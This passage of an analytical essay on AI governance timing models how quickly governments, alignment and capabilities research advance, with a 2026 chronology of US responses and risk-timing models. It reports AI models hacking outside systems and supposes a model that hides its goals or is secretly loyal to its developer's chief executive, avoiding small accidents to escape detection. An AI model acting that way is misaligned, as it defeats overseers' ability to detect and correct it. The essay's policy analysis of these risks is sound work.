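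Lawmakers could instead act early and let an agency update the details. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's emergency office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without another law. That would speed up later revisions, but an agency can also spend years on a definition, as happened with the cyber-incident law. Another option is to make developers pay for the harm their systems do. According to one of the institute's articles, this requires no advance agreement about how dangerous AI is, because courts award damages after harm occurs. Liability could therefore avoid one of the slowest stages. But a court can't compensate anyone for an irreversible catastrophe, so liability would prevent one only if the fear of lawsuits over smaller accidents made developers careful enough. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, Marchant came to favor combining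 several imperfect tools and compensating for the flaws of each.

How long a government should wait for better rules depends on the pace of AI. Suppose it could have rules ready in five years with a 50% chance that they address the right danger, or in six years with a 70% chance. In the earlier example, dangerous AI was equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 years from now. The five-year rules would always be ready in time, so they would work in 50% of cases. The six-year rules would be ready in time in 90% of cases and would work in 70% of those, or 63% overall, so the extra year would be worthwhile.

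If AI progress were twice as fast, dangerous AI would arrive between 2.5 and 7.5 years from now. Rules that take five years would then work in 25% of cases and rules that take six years in 21%, so the government should finish them in five. Regulators might also learn more in the sixth year if progress were faster, but waiting would be better only if it raised the chance of addressing the right danger above 83%.

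## Whether governance speeds up when AI does

In the examples so far, governance has taken nine years however fast AI advanced. But governments often act because something has alarmed them, and AI alarms them because of what it can do. If AI advances faster, the alarming events happen sooner, and governments may start responding sooner too.

Suppose the alarming evidence appears a fraction q of the way to dangerous AI, and governments then need r years to respond. At today's pace, governance is ready in

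G = qC + r

If capabilities research becomes c times faster, the evidence appears in qC/c years and dangerous AI arrives in C/c years, but the response still takes r years. Governance is in time when qC/c + r ≤ C/c, which is the same as:

c ≤ (1 − q)C/r

With C at 10, q at 0.6 and r at 3, the evidence appears in year 6 and governance is ready in year 9, as before. But governance is now ready in time if capabilities research speeds up by as much as 33%, instead of 11%. The uneven speed-up in the three-date example made capabilities research 1.2 times as fast and left governance eight months late. If governments react to evidence, the same speed-up moves the evidence to year 5, and governance is ready in year 8, four months before dangerous AI arrives. Alignment is ready in year 6, so the outcome is safe even if safety requires both alignment and governance.

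Governance is still late if both kinds of research go twice as fast. The evidence appears in year 3, dangerous AI arrives in year 5 and governance is ready in year 6, one year late instead of four. The result is similar when the arrival date is uncertain, as in the earlier example. Governance that reacts to evidence is ready in time in 75% of cases at today's pace, in 60% when capabilities research goes 1.2 times as fast, and in none when it goes twice as fast.

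For this kind of governance, only the pace of capabilities research after the evidence appears matters. If that research doubles in speed before the evidence appears and then returns to its old pace, governments still have four years to respond, and they need three. If it doubles in speed only afterward, they have two years, which is too few. Automated AI research could easily produce the second pattern, because a model capable enough to alarm a government may also be capable enough to speed up research.

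### From Mythos to an executive order

The US government's actions in 2026 give some idea of how long a government response takes. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and withheld it from general release. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of large banks to warn them about the model, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that, within ten days, the Treasury and other agencies were seeking access to the model.

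In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House then drafted an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release.

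President Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also joined the last-minute push against the order, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Opponents feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up.

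Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, eight weeks after the meeting with the banks. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own cyber defenses and 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a framework for working with developers. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't oblige developers to do anything, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

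In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since most leading developers had already agreed to tests by CAISI. It described the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies. The public couldn't easily judge the framework. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the president to publish it, in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

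### A binding order that arrived by letter

The government did bind a developer once, when it directed Anthropic on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials could move this fast because they already had the power to impose export controls.

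They had no agreed standard for when to use it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's handling of the problem and a loss of trust.

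The directive also cut off allied governments, many of which were relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the episode as evidence that the government needs a more stable system of rules. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a power to block releases, and the company objected to the lack of a transparent legal process rather than to the power itself.

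### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The next warning came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported less serious incidents of its own. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the CEOs agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for something stricter.

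The Accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and announced the first deadlines after meeting the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

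According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the standards are due and will write those standards themselves.

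| Date in 2026 | Measure | Days after the bank meeting | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | More companies agree to tests by CAISI | 28 | Voluntary |
| June 2 | Executive order | 56 | Voluntary |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | 66 | Binding for 18 days |
| September 29 | Accord | 175 | Voluntary |
| December 31 | First deadlines under the Accord | 268 | Voluntary |

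These are short delays compared with the years that Europe's AI Act took. If 268 days were enough for a full response, governance in the example could tolerate capabilities research going more than five times as fast. But r is the time needed to set up working rules, and the voluntary measures fall short of that because none of them lets anyone stop a company that breaks its promises.

### How much of this was a reaction to AI?

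Each measure's subject followed from what AI had done. The June order was mostly about cybersecurity, and it covers models based on their hacking ability rather than a date or an amount of computing power, so faster progress would bring models under it sooner. The Accord's promise about unauthorized access came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

Politics had more influence on the strength and timing of the measures. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow pace of the work and thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The companies signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were angry about new data centers. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies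 hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The industry had influence too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

These causes are hard to separate, since voters worry about AI partly because of what it can do. Faster progress might make them worry sooner, but it wouldn't bring an election forward.

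Elections can also reverse governance. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). A proposed rule on regular reporting was dropped along with it, although *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that the rule would only have required about five companies to send an email every few months. When Mythos appeared 15 months later, the government had to rebuild some of what it had abandoned. The formula leaves out such reversals because it only allows governance to move forward.

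### Preparing before the evidence

Governments could do some of the work in advance. Winter and Bullock want them to avoid strict rules for now but build the ability to impose good ones quickly. A regulator takes years to set up, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

Suppose two of the three years in the example go to building this capacity and one goes to deciding on the rules and imposing them. If the capacity-building starts today, it finishes in year 2, and governance is ready in year 7 instead of year 9. The largest speed-up at which governance is still ready in time rises from 1.33 to 3.33 times. With a larger speed-up, dangerous AI arrives in less than three years, which is too soon even if capacity-building starts today.

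This changes what happens when both kinds of research double in speed. The evidence appears in year 3, governance is ready in year 4, dangerous AI is due in year 5 and alignment is ready in year 6. Alignment is still a year late, but the government now has a year in which it could impose the delay that alignment needs. Uniform compression then need not end in catastrophe, if the rules include a power to halt dangerous projects.

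Winter and Bullock also want rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition is met, and definitions that an agency can update. They illustrate the need with California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading reasoning model.

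Some of their proposals would bring the evidence to governments earlier. According to a New York Times report described by Basu, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees who take such warnings to the government have limited legal protection. SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, and other protections generally apply only when someone has broken a law. A bill in the US Senate would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers. If measures like this meant the evidence arrived 50% of the way to dangerous AI instead of 60%, governance could tolerate a speed-up of 1.67 times without any other preparation.

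The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes 23 recommendations along similar lines. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and government and industry to develop ways of verifying what other people's AI hardware is doing. This would include test sites and a data center whose activities outsiders could fully verify. The United States could also use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Rivals that don't trust each other are unlikely to sign a treaty they can't check, so without this work a treaty might have to wait until the verification technology is ready. The institute favors measures that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

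Winter and Bullock want preparation now but would have the rules themselves wait for evidence, because governments are very bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. People who want strict rules now will find this approach too passive, and Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if dangerous AI is imminent.

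They also argue that governments should spend almost any amount on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted. This argument is more convincing for spending than for legal powers. An unused laboratory only wastes money, but a future government might misuse a legal power that turned out to be unnecessary.

The events of May suggest a more practical difficulty. The draft order was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing, but one morning of phone calls still stopped it for nearly two weeks. If governments won't prepare until they see frightening evidence, the two years of building can't start before then, and the advantage is lost.

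### Giving governments AI tools

Researchers at Forethought think AI itself could help institutions keep up. It could draft rules, summarize thousands of public comments, watch for signs that a company is breaking its commitments, and search for terms that two governments would both accept. It could also help test models. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources to examine every model submitted, since developers recently released six in three months.

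As in research, the gain depends on how much of the response AI can take over. Suppose AI can do half of the three years' work ten times as fast. The response then takes 1.65 years, and governance can keep up with a speed-up of up to 2.4 times. If AI did that half instantly, the limit would rise only to 2.67, because the other half would still take a year and a half.

That half includes elections, hearings, court cases and the ratification of treaties, which are deliberately slow so that people can take part. Verification also depends on physical work. An AI might design a verifiable data center in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it and persuade a foreign government to let inspectors in.

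If progress became very fast, even short procedures would be too slow. The Institute for Progress considers a scenario in which jumps as large as the one to Mythos happen every week or every day. At one a week, four more would occur before the government finished a 30-day examination of the first.

AI tools also help the people a government is trying to regulate. A company can use AI to write objections as quickly as an agency can answer them. The companies being regulated also make most of the best tools, so a regulator might depend on a developer's model to check that developer's work, and the model might miss the same problems the developer did.

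### Haste and concentrated power

Governments usually act fastest when few people have to agree. The June directive took effect immediately because officials didn't need a vote, a public consultation or a published test. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect a worse response if a public AI model causes a major cyberattack before there is an orderly process. They think the choice is between careful rules now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. The Institute for Progress has a similar worry about a general ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also deny people computing power for solving other problems.

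The June order was milder, but it also gave officials some power over competition. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the order covers, and the government can help choose which organizations get early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein support such a system but acknowledge that it lets officials favor some organizations over others.

A national security directive that Trump issued three days after the order goes further, telling agencies to make sure that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on. There are good military reasons for this, but refusing to supply a model is also one of the few ways a company could resist a government that was misusing it. A president who could shut down any model by letter, and whom no company could refuse, would have much of what an AI-assisted coup requires. Removing checks on the executive to speed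 up the government's response may therefore reduce the risk from misaligned AI but increase the risk of people misusing AI. An emergency power that expired after a month unless legislators renewed it would be almost as fast to use and much harder to abuse.

### Warnings that come too late

In this model, whether governance responds in time depends on q, and nobody knows what q is. If a response takes three years, then at today's pace the evidence has to appear before AI is 70% of the way to being dangerous, and at twice that pace, before it is 40% of the way. If the evidence appears at 80%, governance is a year late even at today's pace. Nobody can tell whether Mythos was an early or a late warning without knowing how capable a dangerous system would be.

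Encouragingly, a convincing demonstration of what Mythos could do was enough to make officials react before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. But neither the demonstration nor the break-ins that followed led to a lasting federal safety requirement for developers. People also tend to underestimate how quickly a problem will grow, even when they can see it. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

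A warning also helps only if it concerns the right danger. The government tested models for hacking ability after a model proved good at hacking, and companies promised to prevent unauthorized access after their agents had broken into other systems. Both measures could miss a model that was hiding its goals or was secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive. Such a model might avoid causing small accidents because they would expose it.

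Preparation helps when a warning comes late but still before the catastrophe. If the capacity already exists and the rest of the response takes one year, governments can respond in time to evidence that appears as late as 90% of the way to dangerous AI at today's pace, or 80% at twice the pace. But if the first visible sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself, q is 1 and no response is fast enough. Governments would have to regulate that kind of danger before they had seen it happen, and would risk regulating the wrong thing.

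## When delay lowers risk and when it raises it

The case against speeding up both alignment and capabilities research assumes that reaching advanced AI sooner would not make the world much safer. But delay can also be dangerous, because other threats remain in the meantime and companies keep running the risky models they already have.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a condition, from step risks, which come from making a transition, however long it takes. Someone camping under an unstable cliff faces a state risk and is safer the sooner they leave. Someone who has to cross a minefield faces a step risk, and running across won't make them safer, but waiting for a better map could. Delay raises state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to prepare.

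### Other dangers in the meantime

Stephen McAleese compared the two kinds of risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about 50 years of alignment research would bring the risk close to zero. If both guesses are right, a year's delay would remove about one percentage point of risk.

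McAleese used figures from Ord's book *The Precipice* to estimate how much risk the same year of delay would add. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 per century each. Together, these state risks come to about 0.003% a year, so delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

The comparison is closer for the step risks of other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for technologies nobody has foreseen add up to about 8% this century. An aligned superintelligence might help people handle these technologies safely, which is a reason to build it before they arrive. If the 8% were spread evenly over the century, each year of waiting would add about 0.08% risk. That is a twelfth of the risk McAleese expected a year of alignment research to remove, but alignment research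 could have diminishing returns. If the yearly reduction in risk from this research halved every ten years, waiting would start to raise total risk after about 36 years.

McAleese's estimates are very rough. If alignment research removes only a tenth as much risk as McAleese guessed, the gain from waiting a year almost disappears. But governments could delay the other dangerous technologies instead of rushing to build superintelligence before them, which would leave alignment researchers as much time as before.

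### Benefits for people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

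(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a constant rate r, and people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

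t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the result is negative. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays in years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

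The longest delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If it achieves very little, people die during a wait that barely reduces the risk, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also tries versions in which people are more reluctant to gamble with their lives, which lengthens some of the delays but doesn't radically change the results.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers will then be able to study the real system and use its help. The fastest gains might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress. He therefore favors moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer would launch soon if the system kept passing tests and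 wait longer if it kept failing them.

Hurrying first and pausing later would suit governments that respond to evidence, because the pause would give them time to act on what they had seen. It would be worse for governments that need a fixed number of years from now, which would gain time only if the pause lasted longer than the time developers had saved by hurrying.

Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. His formula treats waiting as harmful because about 2.5% of people die each year. Someone who wants to maximize the chance that humanity survives would count only the dangers that could end it, about 0.08% a year by Ord's figures. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then about 39 years instead of nine. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best in theory if future generations count and the delay makes extinction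 less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyze this view too but left it out because the paper was already long.

Maximizing life expectancy is also a questionable goal. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone dies. The model would then justify killing 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

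Even people alive today have different interests, since the old and the sick can't wait as long as the young and healthy. But older people don't all favor acceleration. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and in *full speed ahead* he calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The people who decide when to launch may also accept more risk than is good for everyone else. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one. Spreading safety techniques might then lead such people to launch sooner, as in Trammell's model of risk compensation.

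### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Faster progress can make catastrophe itself less likely, even if nobody counts the other benefits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which the danger at any moment depends on how advanced technology is. Let δ(A) be the danger per year when technology is at level A, and let v(A) be the speed at which society passes that level. The cumulative risk is

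H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At twice the speed, society spends half as long at every level, so H halves. If H was 1.39, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 50%.

Halting technological progress leads to catastrophe in the long run, because even a small danger eventually causes one if it never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. Faster progress helps only if technology eventually becomes safe, because otherwise a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed.

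Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect technology to become safe because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as the economy grows, as some kinds of pollution have. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument because, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, it treated consumption as the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 version answers the objection by tying risk to technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also criticizes the argument for assuming that people are still in charge and able to coordinate when they realize how dangerous their technology is, which may not be true of advanced AI.

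The result also requires what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the danger speeds up equally. They give an example where this fails because safety policies improve on their own schedule. The danger in year t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and dividing by (1 + t)² represents the effect of the policies. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and the policies don't speed up, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI could resemble this example if governance lags behind the technology.

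If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total step risk. But each experiment may be more dangerous if people run them in quick succession. Faster growth then raises step risk, which limits how fast growth should be. In the latest version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add in a revised abstract (2025) that this rate "may easily be high".

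### A model of AI takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and step risk to the months of an AI takeoff. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows through research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard, or its rate per month, is

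[h(F) + k(F) × pace]e^(−S)

where pace is how fast F is rising.

State risk, h(F), is the monthly danger of running a model with capability F. Step risk, k(F), is the danger of each unit of capability gained, so it adds more danger per month when capability grows faster. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Suppose a developer takes two months to get from one level of capability to the next. Running the models adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard each month, and the advance itself adds 0.04, for a total of 0.08. If the developer takes four months instead, the hazard from running the models doubles to 0.08 and the total rises to 0.12. Going slower is worthwhile only if the extra safety research reduces that total by more than a third.

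Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's judgments of an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He attributes half of the danger to state risk and half to step risk. In this scenario, AI gets through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three-quarters of the danger.

The AI Futures Project also judged in its policy proposal that regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reach that figure. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months would then leave about 36% of it, lowering the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Running the first model during the pause adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

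The 8.3% is therefore an estimate of safety productivity that assumes the judgments and Gan's interpretation of them are right, not a measurement. Other people's judgments differ widely. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%.

### Limiting danger and delay at the same time

A regulator might want to promise that the hazard never exceeds a ceiling, and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan sets the ceiling at about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies, and asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

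Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If they used all the developer's computing power and had the fitted productivity of 8.3%, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. They would have 30 months before the deadline, the original 18 plus the extra year. If their productivity were below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no plan could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

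That calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI, so 0.57 may not be enough. Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original 18-month path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe under this plan is 8% at 0.69 and 2% at the fitted value. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

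Under this plan, customers would get no service until month 30 and would lose 13% of the value of the developer's services over five years. If a regulator could be sure that safety productivity was at least the fitted value, the developer could keep both promises with 7.5 months of initial safety research, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better measurements of safety productivity could therefore greatly reduce these losses.

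If safety research achieves nothing, slowing takeoff can raise the chance of catastrophe. One of the rules Gan tests guarantees minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, leaving 7.7% for capabilities research. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models run for longer. Another rule makes capabilities researchers use models that are 21 months old. It adds 16.8 points because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

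A ceiling can raise risk in the same way. In a version where safety research has a quarter of the fitted productivity but the full-speed risk is still 75%, the developer must slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that takeoff comes more than four years late. The chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, because even a low monthly hazard adds up over that many years.

### When to wait

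For a short pause, the reduction in cumulative hazard per month is about

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.12. The value of a month then falls, and after month 15.9 it is negative. By then the current model is dangerous to run, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

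This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan finds that a later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and if knowledge gained from weaker models loses value. If productivity triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month 9.2. That pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one. A developer that isn't sure when to pause therefore gives up little by starting at once and avoids the possibly large loss from waiting too long.

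The takeoff in Gan's model also starts from much stronger AI than exists today, so a pause that is early in the model may come fairly late by the calendar. The two pieces of advice are therefore more similar than they seem.

### What happens if both speeds double

Gan doesn't examine uniform compression, but we can infer its effect from the equations. If safety knowledge and capability both grow twice as fast, developers have the same safety knowledge at every level of capability. Step risk stays the same, but state risk halves because dangerous models run for half as long. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.04, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%.

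The table applies the same calculation to the speed-ups in the three-date example and to a case where only capabilities research speeds up. The percentages are based on Gan's scenario, so they are as uncertain as its inputs.

| Speed of safety research | Speed of capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 87% |

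Safety research doesn't have to speed up as much as capabilities research to keep risk from rising. If capabilities research doubles in speed, the chance of catastrophe stays at 75% as long as safety research becomes about 1.57 times as fast, because the shorter exposure to dangerous models makes up for the difference.

In the three-date example, uniform compression never prevented a catastrophe because the example left out the danger of running models during the wait. Gan's model includes this danger but leaves out laws and institutions, and it assumes that safety knowledge can speed up without limit. The claim that uniform compression does harm therefore has to depend on something that doesn't speed up, such as governance or serial research.

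The same equations show how much of the protection would have to lag for uniform compression to raise the risk. Suppose part of S comes from laws, institutions and serial research that keep their old pace, while everything else doubles in speed. If that part supplies half of the protection at today's pace, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 77%. The threshold is about 43%, below which uniform compression lowers the risk. Real laws don't build up this smoothly, and some have no effect until they are complete. Still, people who disagree about uniform compression could make the dispute much clearer by saying how much of the protection they expect to come from work that can't be hurried.

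The inference also assumes that going faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. A developer in a hurry might skip tests or misread a warning. If doubling the pace makes each step 50% more dangerous, the added step risk cancels the reduction in state risk. If it makes each step twice as dangerous, the chance of catastrophe rises to 82%.

Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of human control, which leaves out coups and other deliberate misuse. Someone who worries mainly about misuse should expect governance to provide much more of the protection, and should be more concerned about uniform compression.

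### Computing power that builds up during a pause

If chip factories keep working during a pause, the resulting hardware overhang lets developers catch up quickly afterward. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and then returns to full speed delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months. A government that needed a full extra year to finish its rules would therefore get less than half of that time.

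Faster catch-up after a pause can lower state risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous, but the developer then gets through the more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.20. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead.

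This result also depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about a buildup of computing power usually expect faster steps to be more dangerous. Bostrom fears that after a pause in which the world had no chance to get used to weaker AI, the buildup could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress.

McAleese adds that cheap and plentiful hardware would let more organizations build superintelligence, including small ones that couldn't afford a safety team. More competitors would probably worsen the race, and governments would find small projects harder to notice. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence. Slowing hardware progress as well would prevent this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to keep improving their products.

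A regulator could instead limit how quickly development resumes. Gan's plan that begins with a year of safety research includes such a limit, so every level of capability arrives a full year late. But the limit would have to stay in force for the whole 18 months after the pause. If it lapsed early, the developer could use the computing power it had built up to make up much of the lost time.

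## Slowing capabilities on purpose

If alignment and governance both lag behind capabilities, developers can hold capabilities back until the other two catch up, which people in AI policy call pacing. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as one of three "security factors", along with progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. Restraint can make up for weakness in the other two, because a developer that can't align a stronger system, or can't tell how dangerous it would be, can still decide not to build it.

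Delaying dangerous AI gives governments more time to prepare, which speeding up alignment research does not. In the earlier example with an uncertain arrival date, a one-year delay raises the chance that alignment is ready in time from 30% to 40%, and the chance that governance is ready from 60% to 70%.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

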